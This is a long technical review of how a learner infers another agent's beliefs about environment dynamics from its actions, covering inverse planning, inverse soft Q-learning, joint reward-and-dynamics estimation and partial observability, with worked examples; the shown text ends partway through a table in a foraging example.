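# Inferring what a partner believes about how its environment works

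## How an action shows what an agent believes about its environment

Inferring beliefs about dynamics is a problem in both cognitive science and machine learning. One agent, the learner, watches another, the partner, and infers from the partner's actions what the partner expects those actions to do. Each may be a person or a machine. The dynamics of an environment are the rules for how actions change it, such as how far a ball flies when a player hits it or how soon a loaded truck stops when the driver brakes. An agent plans according to what it believes these rules are, and those beliefs may be wrong.

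Some errors about dynamics are widespread and systematic. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that people's judgements of how projectiles move are closer to the Aristotelian theory of impetus than to Newton's mechanics, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. A driver who makes this error brakes too late. An observer who assumes the driver understands the physics must blame something else, such as carelessness or a wish to crash. Reddy and colleagues instead argue that an action that works badly in the real world may be close to the best one under the dynamics the person believes in, so an observer who knows those beliefs can explain the action without inventing a strange goal.

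### States, actions and two sets of dynamics

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that makes one choice after another. A state, s, is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action, a, is something the agent can do there. The real dynamics are the probabilities

T(s′ | s, a)

with which action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate the idea with golf. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball; an action is a choice of club and shot; the dynamics carry the uncertainty about where the ball ends up, which is greater for difficult shots.

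The believed dynamics have the same form,

B(s′ | s, a)

and are the probabilities on which the partner plans, right or wrong. A golfer who thinks that her drive carries 200 metres when it carries 170 has a B that differs from T. Reddy and colleagues call B the internal dynamics; other authors speak of a subjective model.

The reward, R(s, a, s′), is the number that the partner places on a step from s to s′ by way of a. It stands for goals and preferences, and costs enter it as negative numbers. The policy, π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. What ties the policy to the other quantities is the value of an action, meaning the total reward the partner expects from taking it and then carrying on:

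Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. The partner weighs each outcome by the probability it believes that outcome has, so its choice of action depends on B rather than on the real dynamics, T. T determines only what happens after the partner acts.

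Real agents do not always take the action with the highest value, and most models allow for this with soft-optimal choice:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the partner. The partner is more likely to choose better actions, and the choice precision, β, sets how much more likely. When β is zero, the partner picks at random, and as β grows, the partner almost always picks the best action. Reddy and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. They also define V(s) as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of Q, while the older convention uses the value of the best action. The two conventions give the same action probabilities for a single choice with nothing after it.

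Allowing for noise in the partner's choices makes the model more realistic, and it also matters for the inference. If the learner assumed that the partner always chose the best action, any action that was second best under some belief would have probability zero under that belief, and a single mistake by the partner would rule the belief out permanently. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing β, which sets how reliably the partner is assumed to pick the best action. A high value fits efficient behaviour very well but erratic behaviour very badly, while a low value fits most behaviour moderately well and none of it closely.

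### Beliefs about rules and beliefs about facts

A partner can be wrong about its environment's dynamics or about its current state, and ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two. "The bridge is slippery" is a belief about dynamics because it concerns what will happen if somebody steps onto the bridge. "The key is in the box" is a belief about the current state because it concerns what is true now, whatever anyone does next. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give an everyday example of a mistake about the state. Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He presumably wanted a book and falsely believed that the library was open, though he understood how doors work.

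Opening the box shows where the key is, but looking at the bridge may not show how slippery it is. To learn that, someone has to cross it, perhaps many times. Mistaken beliefs about rules also affect more tasks. A mistake about the key spoils plans that need the key, but a person who misjudges how a robot arm responds to a joystick will make the same mistake in every task with that arm. Reddy and colleagues use this in their method, which gives each task its own reward but assumes one set of beliefs about the dynamics across all tasks, so actions on different tasks all give evidence about those beliefs.

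A modeller can treat slipperiness as a hidden variable in the state, which turns a belief about dynamics into a belief about a hidden fact. The two kinds of belief still call for different evidence, and a learner that allows for mistakes in only one of them will misinterpret mistakes in the other.

### Planning, and two ways of running it backwards

Any two of an agent's goal, its policy and the environment's dynamics constrain the third. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use this to relate their work to two older lines of research.

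| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dynamics and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and dynamics | Goal |
| Inference of dynamics | Policy and goal | Dynamics |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the partner's behaviour. Its usual versions assume the partner plans with the real dynamics, so they compute Q with T instead of B. If the partner plans with different dynamics, the resulting error can only appear in the inferred reward. The task in the table's last row is to infer B with the goal held fixed.

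Depending on what the learner assumes about the partner, it can recover either the environment's real dynamics or the partner's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues mainly try to recover the real dynamics. They argue that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have an approximately correct model of the environment. They also give a variant in which the agent need only act nearly optimally according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. In both cases, the learner needs to know the agent's policy for several goals. They compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner can fully determine the reward only if it knows the optimal policy in several environments.

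Developmental psychologists studied the relation between environment, action and goal much earlier. Baker and colleagues (2009) report experiments by Gergely, Csibra and co-workers in which infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move on a screen. Given any two of the three elements, the infants could infer the likely third. The environment meant the physical layout, such as whether an obstacle stood in the way, and the experimenters' account did not require the infants to attribute beliefs to the shapes.

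### From reading goals to reading beliefs

Inverse planning is a way to infer an agent's goals or beliefs by asking which of them would make its actions sensible. It was first used to infer goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, inverted a model of rational action to infer where a figure in a simple animated world was heading, and Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe named the approach in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze with three possible goals and, at pauses, rated how likely each goal was. The model calculated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using soft-optimal planning to determine how likely the dot's path was under each goal. When the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it, both the viewers and the model lowered their estimates for the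 goal beyond the gap, because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut. The model assumed that the dot's beliefs matched the environment. In 2011 Baker and colleagues dropped this assumption for beliefs about the state of the environment. In one scenario, a hungry student passes a Korean food truck, walks around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he had hoped to find the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene. The model inferred beliefs and desires together, and its output correlated with viewers' ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. When the model instead assumed that the student knew where every truck stood, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, found similar results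 over 73 scenarios, with correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

These figures measure agreement between a model and human onlookers. The students were animated markers with no beliefs, so the figures are evidence about how people reason, and only indirect evidence about whether such reasoning recovers what a real agent thinks. In the 2017 experiment, a simple rule based on features of the motion predicted the belief ratings (0.77) about as well as the full model did, but it did much worse on the desire ratings (0.62).

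These models also did not allow for a partner who is wrong about the rules. In the 2009 mazes, every move succeeded. In the 2011 study, a valid move failed with a small fixed probability, and the student used that exact probability in planning. The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Its candidate explanations are that she is acting erratically, that she has changed her mind about where to go, and that she has finished an errand on the way. They do not include the possibility that she is mistaken about what her actions will achieve.

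*Cause and Intent* (Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2009) models beliefs about what actions bring about. In one of its stories, a coworker at a plant nursery pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on some dying flowers at the same time, and by the end of the day the flowers are growing again. These events don't show whether one liquid would have been enough, but the coworker's choice suggests that both were needed. Pouring takes effort, so somebody who understands the plants and wants them to recover would not bother with a second liquid if one were enough. Fifteen participants divided a $100 bet among five causal explanations for each story, and for this one they put the most money on "both together, but neither alone". They bet less on that explanation when the participant, who had merely found the liquids among the coworker's supplies, did the pouring. Goodman and colleagues assume that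 the actor's belief is true, so the onlooker can learn about the flowers by working out what the coworker thinks. Without that assumption, the same calculation still yields the coworker's belief, but the onlooker can no longer treat that belief as a fact about the flowers.

Teachers can use this more cautious version to diagnose a student's misconceptions. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, set out to infer a student's beliefs automatically from what the student does (the "learners" are the partners here). A fuller treatment, *Inferring learners knowledge from their actions*, models the student as a planner whose choices in a Markov decision process depend on beliefs about how actions affect the environment. In two laboratory experiments, the model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment, which is more direct evidence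 than agreement with onlookers. Direct evidence also comes from a nonhuman primate that controlled a brain-machine interface. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, found that an inferred internal model explained the animal's neural control signals significantly better than the device's real dynamics did.

### The bridge and the road

For example, the partner might be a traveller choosing between a bridge and a road to a destination worth 10 points. Taking the bridge deducts 1 point, and taking the road deducts 4. A traveller who slips on the bridge still loses the 1 point and doesn't get the 10. The road is safe. The learner knows all of this but not how likely the partner thinks slipping is. It considers two possibilities, that the partner believes the probability is 0.1 or that the partner believes it is 0.5.

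The learner starts by planning on the partner's behalf, once under each belief.

- Bridge, if the partner believes 0.1: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- Bridge, if the partner believes 0.5: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- Road, under either belief: 10 − 4 = 6

Soft-optimal choice turns these values into probabilities. With a choice precision of 1, the partner takes the road with probability

P(road | believes 0.1) = exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(8)) = 403 / (403 + 2,981) = 0.12

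P(road | believes 0.5) = exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)) = 403 / (403 + 55) = 0.88

The partner now takes the road. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each belief in the light of that action. It multiplies the prior probability of the belief by the probability of the action under it, and then divides by the total over all the beliefs on the list:

P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) / Σ P(action | belief′) × P(belief′)

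Suppose that the learner began with even odds, 0.5 on each belief. Then

P(believes 0.5 | road) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88

That the answer equals one of the choice probabilities is an accident of the even prior and of the symmetry of 8 and 4 around 6. If the partner comes back another day and takes the road again, the learner uses 0.88 and 0.12 as its new prior:

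P(believes 0.5 | road twice) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.774 / 0.789 = 0.98

This second step assumes that the partner's belief stayed the same between the trips. Each road choice multiplies the odds that the partner holds the 0.5 belief by about 7.4, and each bridge choice divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

The learner's confidence depends on both the prior and the choice precision. A learner who starts with a probability of 0.1 that the partner believes in 0.5 raises it to 0.45 after one road choice and 0.86 after two. If the learner starts at even odds, one road choice raises the probability to 0.73 when the precision is 0.5 and to 0.98 when it is 2. A learner who overestimates how carefully the partner chooses will therefore become confident too quickly.

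What a learner infers also depends on which candidate beliefs it considers. Bridge and road are worth the same to a partner who believes the slip probability is 0.3, so choices between them mostly show whether the partner's belief is above or below 0.3. A third candidate, a partner who believes 0.9, would take the road with probability 0.998, close to the 0.88 for a partner who believes 0.5. Ten road choices in a row therefore favour 0.9 over 0.5 by only about 3.5 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single road choice gives for 0.5 over 0.1. After those ten choices, a learner that considered only the original two candidates would be almost certain of 0.5, and it could be badly wrong about how dangerous the partner thinks the bridge is.

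These calculations use neither the real slip probability nor the result of any crossing. Reddy and colleagues contrast this with ordinary methods for learning dynamics, which fit a model to records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Inferring the partner's belief requires only the state and the action, because the partner chose based on the outcome it expected, which may differ from the actual one. If this partner had crossed the bridge and fallen, the fall would have been evidence about the bridge, not about what the partner believed when it chose to cross. To tell whether the partner is mistaken, the learner must compare the inferred belief with the real dynamics. A partner who keeps to the road loses 2 on every trip if the real slip probability is 0.1, but is choosing well if it is 0.5.

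Every line of the calculation, on the other hand, depends on the partner's reward. The learner took the 10, the 1 and the 4 as known and used them to compute the values before applying Bayes' rule, although a dislike of bridges could produce the same two trips by road. Reddy and colleagues make the same assumption when they fit believed dynamics to people's actions on tasks with known rewards. Their algorithm can in principle work without it, but they report that unknown rewards usually make the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

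## Fitting believed dynamics to observed actions

The learner in the bridge example compared two candidate beliefs. More often the candidates form a continuous range, and the learner searches it for the belief that makes the partner's actions most probable. If the traveller believes the slip probability is p, the bridge is worth 9 − 10p and the road 6, so the road is worth 10p − 3 more than the bridge. Suppose the traveller takes the road on six trips out of ten. Under soft-optimal choice with a precision of 1, the road has a probability of 0.6 when it is worth log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the bridge. Setting 10p − 3 equal to this difference gives a p of about 0.34. If the traveller takes the road on all ten trips, the fit keeps improving as p rises, so the estimate is 1.

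A model trained on recorded outcomes would miss a false belief. The golfer's drives all carry 170 metres, so the model would predict 170. Her belief that they carry 200 shows only in her choices, such as aiming across a lake she cannot clear. Reddy and colleagues therefore fit the believed dynamics only to state-action pairs.

The bridge is an easy case because each trip is one decision whose value can be written on one line. In a longer task, the value of an action depends on everything the partner expects to do afterwards, so changing one believed probability changes values throughout the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that inference from behaviour normally means solving the whole planning problem again for each candidate. The number of operations in a single pass of the simplest solution method is proportional to the number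 of actions times the square of the number of states. Rafferty and colleagues kept the computation manageable by having the learner pick from a fixed list of candidate models. Reddy and colleagues wanted to fit continuous quantities, such as the strength of a force, in environments with too many states to list.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Inverse soft Q-learning starts from several training tasks whose rewards the learner knows, such as reaching different targets in a navigation problem. The learner watches the partner attempt all of them, then fits a separate value function, Q_i, for each task i and a single model of the believed dynamics, B, for all the tasks. The value functions have to differ because a step to the left is good for one target and bad for another.

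Soft-optimal choice links the value functions to the observed actions: a good Q_i gives high probability to what the partner did on task i. The soft Bellman equation, which is the earlier formula for Q(s, a), links the value functions to the beliefs. The difference between its two sides is the Bellman error:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ B(s′ | s, a) × [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

where V_i(s) is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of Q_i(s, a) over all actions. The learner looks for the value functions and the dynamics model that make the observed actions most probable, subject to the constraint that δ_i(s, a) is zero for every task, state and action.

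Economists derived the same equation independently. Rawat and Rust explain that Rust derived it in 1988 for people who always choose their best option but whose tastes vary a little from one occasion to the next in ways an observer cannot see. If that hidden variation follows a particular bell-like distribution, averaging over it gives the soft-optimal formula and the logarithm in V. On this reading, the partner makes no mistakes in choosing, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see how its tastes vary. Both readings lead to the same equation, so a fit of this kind cannot show which is right.

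Enforcing the constraint exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues replace it with a penalty and minimise

cost = −Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the partner's observed actions, and the second over tasks, states and actions. The weight ρ sets how heavily inconsistencies are penalised. A standard optimisation routine adjusts the value functions and the dynamics model together, which avoids solving the planning problem from scratch for every candidate belief.

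B appears only in the penalty, so without that term the value functions could match the partner's actions closely whatever B was. The observed actions shape the value functions, and the penalty then favours whichever dynamics would make those values consistent. How well this works depends on how well the penalty measures error, and Rawat and Rust describe a general weakness of Bellman errors. If a value function is too high by the same amount C everywhere, its Bellman error is only (1 − γ)C, so with γ at 0.99 an overestimate of 10 gives an error of 0.1. A uniform overestimate does no harm here, since action probabilities depend only on differences between values, but a small penalty still doesn't prove that the fitted values are nearly right.

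Continuous states, such as positions and speeds, cause two further difficulties. The learner cannot add up the penalty over infinitely many states, so Reddy and colleagues evaluate it at a sample of states collected by letting a random policy act in the real environment. The fitted value function then has to generalise from states that random behaviour reaches to states that the partner reaches on purpose. The second difficulty is the sum over next states inside δ, which they remove by choosing a deterministic model, in which the partner expects one next state from each action. This restricts what the partner can believe. The model can represent a traveller who is sure of slipping or sure of crossing, but not one who thinks that the odds are three in ten.

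Reddy and colleagues mention sampling next states as an alternative but do not pursue it. Rawat and Rust show, however, that in ordinary reinforcement learning, squaring an error computed from one random outcome adds the variance of that outcome to the result. Here B is itself being adjusted, so the extra term would favour beliefs with less uncertainty, whatever the partner thought.

### What one training task leaves open

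Several dynamics models usually explain the same actions equally well. Reddy and colleagues describe an extreme case that can arise when the partner has performed only one task. In the fitted model, the partner may expect every action, in every state, to lead straight to the best possible next state, such as the target. Any action would then be a sensible attempt to get there.

Taken literally, the belief that every button leads to the target explains the actions rather weakly. All the buttons would then be equally good, so a soft-optimal partner would be equally likely to press any of them. A model in which the pressed button leads to the target and the others lead somewhere worse fits better. With only one task, the actions don't contradict that model either.

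A small example shows how further tasks help. The partner stands near the middle of a grid of 49 cells and has four buttons. The target is the cell directly above, and the partner presses button 2 every time. If another button had seemed just as good, the partner would have used it about as often, so button 2 must be the only one the partner expects to lead up. Buttons 1, 3 and 4 could each lead to any of the other 48 cells, which leaves 48³ = 110,592 deterministic beliefs that fit the behaviour. The partner then presses button 1 when the target is the cell on the right, and button 4 when it is the cell below. Only button 3 is still in doubt, with 46 possible destinations. If the partner presses it when the target is on the left, one belief remains. The example depends on B being shared across targets, since a learner that fitted a separate B for each target would still have 110,592 candidates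 for each one after all four tasks.

Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is the action-intent prior, which uses the real dynamics to limit what the partner can believe. It assumes that whatever the partner expects from an action is something that some available action really does:

B(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_int) × f(a_int | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a_int, and f(a_int | s, a) is the probability that a partner who takes action a in state s intends the effect that a_int actually has. The learner fits f and computes B from it. If the partner presses "left" in order to go up, f concentrates its probability on "up".

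In the example with four buttons, the prior limits each button to the four neighbouring cells. The number of possible beliefs falls to 27 after one task, 4 after two and 1 after three. The prior also shrinks the model. On a 49-cell grid with four actions, a full table of believed dynamics has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while a table for f has 784. *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to a robot's own errors by learning to turn the actions the robot planned with an inaccurate model into those it would have chosen with an accurate one.

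The prior suits a partner who has mixed up the controls, but it can exclude other mistakes. If the bridge really fails one time in ten and the road never fails, every mixture of their real outcomes fails at most one time in ten. If a traveller believes the bridge fails half the time, that belief is outside the prior, and the learner cannot infer it from any amount of data.

### Simulated partners with planted beliefs

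Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so they could choose the false belief and check whether the method recovered it. Their simplest environment is a 7 by 7 grid in which four actions move the user one step up, down, left or right. There are 49 tasks, each with a different cell as the target. The user gets a large bonus for reaching the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid and a smaller reward for getting closer. Every attempt lasts at most 100 steps, and the learner received 1,000 demonstrations per training task.

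One simulated user had the action labels scrambled the same way everywhere, so a button the user thought meant "left" moved down in every cell. For another user, the scrambling could vary by location. For instance, "left" might move down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Both users acted almost optimally under their own beliefs but badly in the real grid. Because the grid is small, the learner can store the values and dynamics in tables and compute the penalty at every state, so this experiment tests the basic method without the approximations for continuous states.

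The method recovered accurate dynamics, as measured by how well the fitted model predicted the next state each user expected. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks. The scrambling that was the same everywhere was much easier to recover because there are only 24 ways to match four labels to four directions. If the arrangement can differ in each of the 49 cells, there are 24⁴⁹ possibilities, more than 10⁶⁷, and the learner can't use evidence from one cell to infer the arrangement in another.

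The action-intent prior improved accuracy for the user with uniform scrambling, but its effect varied for the other user. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to beliefs that are severely biased away from reality. However, the prior can express both users' beliefs exactly, because a scrambled label always stands for some real action and f can depend on the state, so the problem must lie in the fitting rather than in what the prior excludes.

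A second environment tests the approximations for continuous states. A simulated user steers a point mass across a unit square with four arrow keys and has to come within 0.02 of a target in at most 200 steps. In the real dynamics, a key press changes the mass's velocity, and the mass keeps moving until another press slows it. The user believes that a key press moves the mass directly and that the mass then stops. This is an extreme version of the neglect of inertia that psychologists have found in people. As a result, the mass oscillates around the target or flies out of the square.

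The learner fitted a linear model with eight numbers, four for each direction of motion. The two directions gave the same results:

| What the number describes | Real dynamics | Recovered belief |
|---|---|---|
| How far the current velocity carries the mass in the next step | 1 | 1 |
| How much velocity remains after the step | 1 | 0 |
| How far a key press moves the mass directly | 0 | 1 |
| How much a key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

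These are the beliefs Reddy and colleagues had given the user. The learner had no access to them. It worked from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks and evaluated the penalty at states from 500 random runs. The action-intent prior would have failed here because no key press moves the mass within the same step in the real dynamics, so no available action leads to the next state this user expects.

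The test favoured the method in some respects. The fitted model had the right form, the user chose actions in the way the learner assumed, and all eight correct answers were either 0 or 1, the ends of the range the learner searched. A person who underestimates inertia without ignoring it would need a value in between, which is probably harder to estimate. The learner also had 49,000 demonstrations, far more than a person would normally supply. When Reddy and colleagues studied people playing the game Lunar Lander, each participant supplied 45.

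Reddy and colleagues say that the main limit on scale is the size of their models of believed dynamics. Their value functions can be neural networks of any size, but in continuous tasks the dynamics models have at most seven parameters by their count (their appendix lists eight for the point mass). Larger models would need better ways of choosing among beliefs that fit equally well. The method also assumes that the partner's beliefs are stationary, meaning that they do not change while the learner is watching. This is reasonable for somebody who has practised with a robot arm and still finds it awkward, but less so for a beginner. The learner must also know the rewards on the training tasks and the real dynamics, though it can learn the dynamics in a separate step from ordinary records of what happened.

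### Estimating the reward as well

The learner can then use B to infer what the partner wants on a new task. For example, a user in the scrambled grid who thinks "left" moves up might press it to reach a cell above. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, so it would infer that the user wants something on the left. A learner that plans with the fitted beliefs would correctly infer that the user wants to reach the cell above.

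Reddy and colleagues tested this in the grid with uniformly scrambled labels. They inferred a reward from the misguided demonstrations, computed the best policy for that reward in the real grid, and measured how much true reward the policy collected. The standard method, which uses the real dynamics, failed to recover useful rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate ones when it used the fitted beliefs instead. They also tried estimating the reward and the beliefs together, without a separate stage of known tasks. This did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs on known tasks first. The difference shows how much the known tasks contribute, but a learner who has none cannot use the better method.

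That joint method was a variant of one by Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. They set out to recover three unknowns from demonstrations: the agent's reward, its beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. For a set of demonstrations D, their likelihood is

P(D) = Π P(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

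The outer product runs over the recorded trajectories and the inner one over the steps of each trajectory. P(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The reward R and the believed dynamics B enter only through the policy π.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes it easier to see what each kind of data determines. If B and T have separate parameters, the observed outcomes determine T but give no information about B. The actions are then the only evidence for both R and B, and a change in R can offset a change in B. The outcomes help to determine B only if the modeller assumes some connection between the agent's beliefs and the truth.

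Herman and colleagues fit the parameters by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each parameter in the direction that raises the likelihood. For the policy, the gradient is

∂ log π(a | s) = ∂Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)

Changing a parameter makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the average value of the available actions. In the bridge example, raising the believed slip probability p lowers the bridge's value at a rate of 10 and does not change the road's value, so the log-probability of the road rises at a rate of 10 times the probability of taking the bridge. This rate is 8.8 when p is 0.1 and 1.2 when p is 0.5, so observing one road choice raises a low estimate of p sharply but a high one only slightly.

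In longer tasks, the change in Q includes changes in the value of all later choices. Herman and colleagues compute it iteratively and prove that the iteration converges to a single answer. They count it as a disadvantage that the learner still has to solve the planning problem again each time it adjusts the parameters. Reddy and colleagues describe the method as intractable for continuous states.

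Herman and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid laid over a satellite image. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 in open terrain and 0.3 in forest, so the agent has to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. The learner estimated 45 transition parameters along with the reward. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict the agent's behaviour well, and it recovered more accurate dynamics. Its advantage persisted when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image.

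In all these experiments, Herman and colleagues set B equal to T, assuming that the agent knew the real dynamics completely. This lets the agent's choices fill gaps in the record. An expert who avoids the forest gives the learner evidence about moving through it, even if the learner never sees the expert try. An onlooker learns about the flowers from the coworker at the nursery in the same way, and both inferences fail if the person being observed is wrong. The experiments therefore support joint estimation as a way to learn about an environment from a competent agent, but they do not test whether it can detect a false belief. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) also uses an expert's choices to learn the real dynamics. It estimates the effects of actions for which data are scarce, given a known reward and an expert who acts almost optimally.

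### Larger models

The strength of the assumed connection between beliefs and reality can itself be a setting. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit the reward and the believed dynamics together by maximising the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

The first term measures how well the model explains the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the expert's supposed beliefs predict what really happened. λ reflects how accurate the learner assumes those beliefs are. When λ is zero, the outcomes don't affect B, and when it is large, B has to match the real dynamics wherever there are data.

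They show the effect of λ in a 5 by 5 grid where an expert travels from one corner to the opposite one. With λ at 0.001, the fitted beliefs included many diagonal moves, which the grid does not allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. A dynamics model fitted only to the recorded outcomes also produced illegal moves, but in roughly random directions. With the beliefs so loosely constrained, the fit made the expert seem too optimistic about how its actions would move it towards the goal, which is a weaker form of the degenerate answer that Reddy and colleagues warn of.

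The error also affected the inferred reward. Wei and colleagues express this reward as a probability for each cell, and the true value for the goal cell is 1. The estimate was 0.21 when λ was 0.001, 0.43 when it was 0.5 and 0.41 when it was 10. They write that the learner cannot otherwise distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

Wei and colleagues then tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where three simulated bodies had to learn to run or hop. They used neural networks to model the dynamics. The learner had ten expert trajectories for each body and a larger set of recorded transitions of varying quality. They compared two versions of their method with four others, including imitation methods that use no dynamics model, on nine combinations of body and data set. Their versions scored highest in six combinations and came very close to the best in two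 more. The version that solves the joint problem in full usually scored higher than the simplified one, but its training was less stable.

This model of believed dynamics is much larger than one with seven or eight parameters. However, the scores measure how well the resulting policy ran or hopped, and nobody had given the experts a false belief for the method to find. In these runs, Wei and colleagues also weighted the accuracy of the dynamics a hundred times as heavily as the term through which the expert's actions influence the dynamics. Their analysis shows that with such a weighting, the fitted dynamics become pessimistic outside the recorded data, which makes the resulting policies robust because they avoid places where the model might be wrong. This pessimism comes from the fitting procedure, and there is no reason to suppose the expert shares it. Wei and colleagues leave finding priors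 that suit biased human demonstrators to future work.

Inference about preferences has been done at a far larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route choice in Google Maps with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Its parameters describe how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. If many drivers avoid a road because they wrongly think it is slow, a model of this kind can only represent that as a dislike of the road. This may do little harm when the goal is to recommend routes that people will accept, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether telling drivers the truth would change their route.

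*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) models agents without trying to infer their beliefs or goals. It writes short computer programs that reproduce an agent's behaviour, and it predicts the actions of people and machines accurately in complex environments. It argues that if a belief is a disposition to act, a distribution over such programs already amounts to a belief. That may be enough to predict what the traveller will do tomorrow. But a program that reads "take the road" doesn't distinguish fear of slipping from dislike of bridges, and the two would lead to different behaviour if somebody repaired the bridge.

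*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers simulated agents' beliefs, desires and goals from the paths they take. The beliefs concern which places are available to visit. The environment is static, and false beliefs "live entirely in b rather than in world dynamics", where b is the belief about availability. The model learns from examples that the simulator labels with the agent's true mental state. This avoids the search through competing explanations during training, but it requires labels that no human partner can provide, and the paper does not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough to determine the agent's mental state.

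## Partners who see only part of the environment

The user in the scrambled grid always knew which cell it was in, so the learner could trace every odd move to a false belief about the controls. Many partners know less about their situation. A driver in fog who brakes late may overestimate how well the brakes grip, or may not have seen how close the next car is.

### One action, two possible errors

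Suppose the partner drives a cart in the dark towards a lamp that flashed once, 12 metres ahead. Each press of a button moves the cart 1 metre. The partner presses six times and stops, 6 metres short. It may know exactly what the button does but think the lamp is only 6 metres away, which is an error about the state. Or it may have the distance right but think each press moves the cart 2 metres, which is an error about the dynamics. Both errors lead to six presses, so the learner cannot tell which one the partner has made, no matter how often it watches this trial.

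Moving the lamp to 20 metres may help the learner tell the two errors apart. A partner who is wrong about the button will press 10 times, and a partner who places every lamp 6 metres too near will press 14 times. But a partner who halves every distance will also press 10 times, so this test works only if the learner already knows how the partner misjudges distance.

A better test is to tell the partner that the lamp is 12 metres away and let it set off in the dark again. It will press 12 times if it was wrong only about the distance, but still six times if it is wrong about the button. Turning on the lights after the cart has stopped would be less useful, because the partner would also see how far six presses had moved the cart and could correct its belief about the button.

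A false belief about dynamics also produces a false belief about the state. After six presses, the partner who overestimates the button's effect wrongly thinks it has reached the lamp.

### Estimating the state from believed dynamics

A partially observable Markov decision process describes this kind of problem. The partner doesn't see the state, s. After each action it receives an observation, o, and O(o | s) is the probability of that observation in state s. The partner keeps a state estimate, b(s), which assigns a probability to every state it might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it revises the estimate:

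b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ B(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum runs over the states the partner might have been in before it acted. The partner uses its believed dynamics, B, to predict what the action has done, then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The partner then chooses an action as before, except that the values, Q(b, a), depend on its estimate b instead of the true state. B therefore affects both what the partner thinks the current state is and what it expects to happen next. The partner can also be wrong about O, for instance by trusting a poor cue too much.

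Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, study a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food in each box comes and goes at random, and the colour shown on the box is an unreliable sign of whether there is any. Pressing a button opens the box and empties it. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes that these numbers are 0.2 and 0.1. If it ignores the colour, its estimate that the box contains food develops as follows:

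| Steps since the last press | Animal's estimate | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
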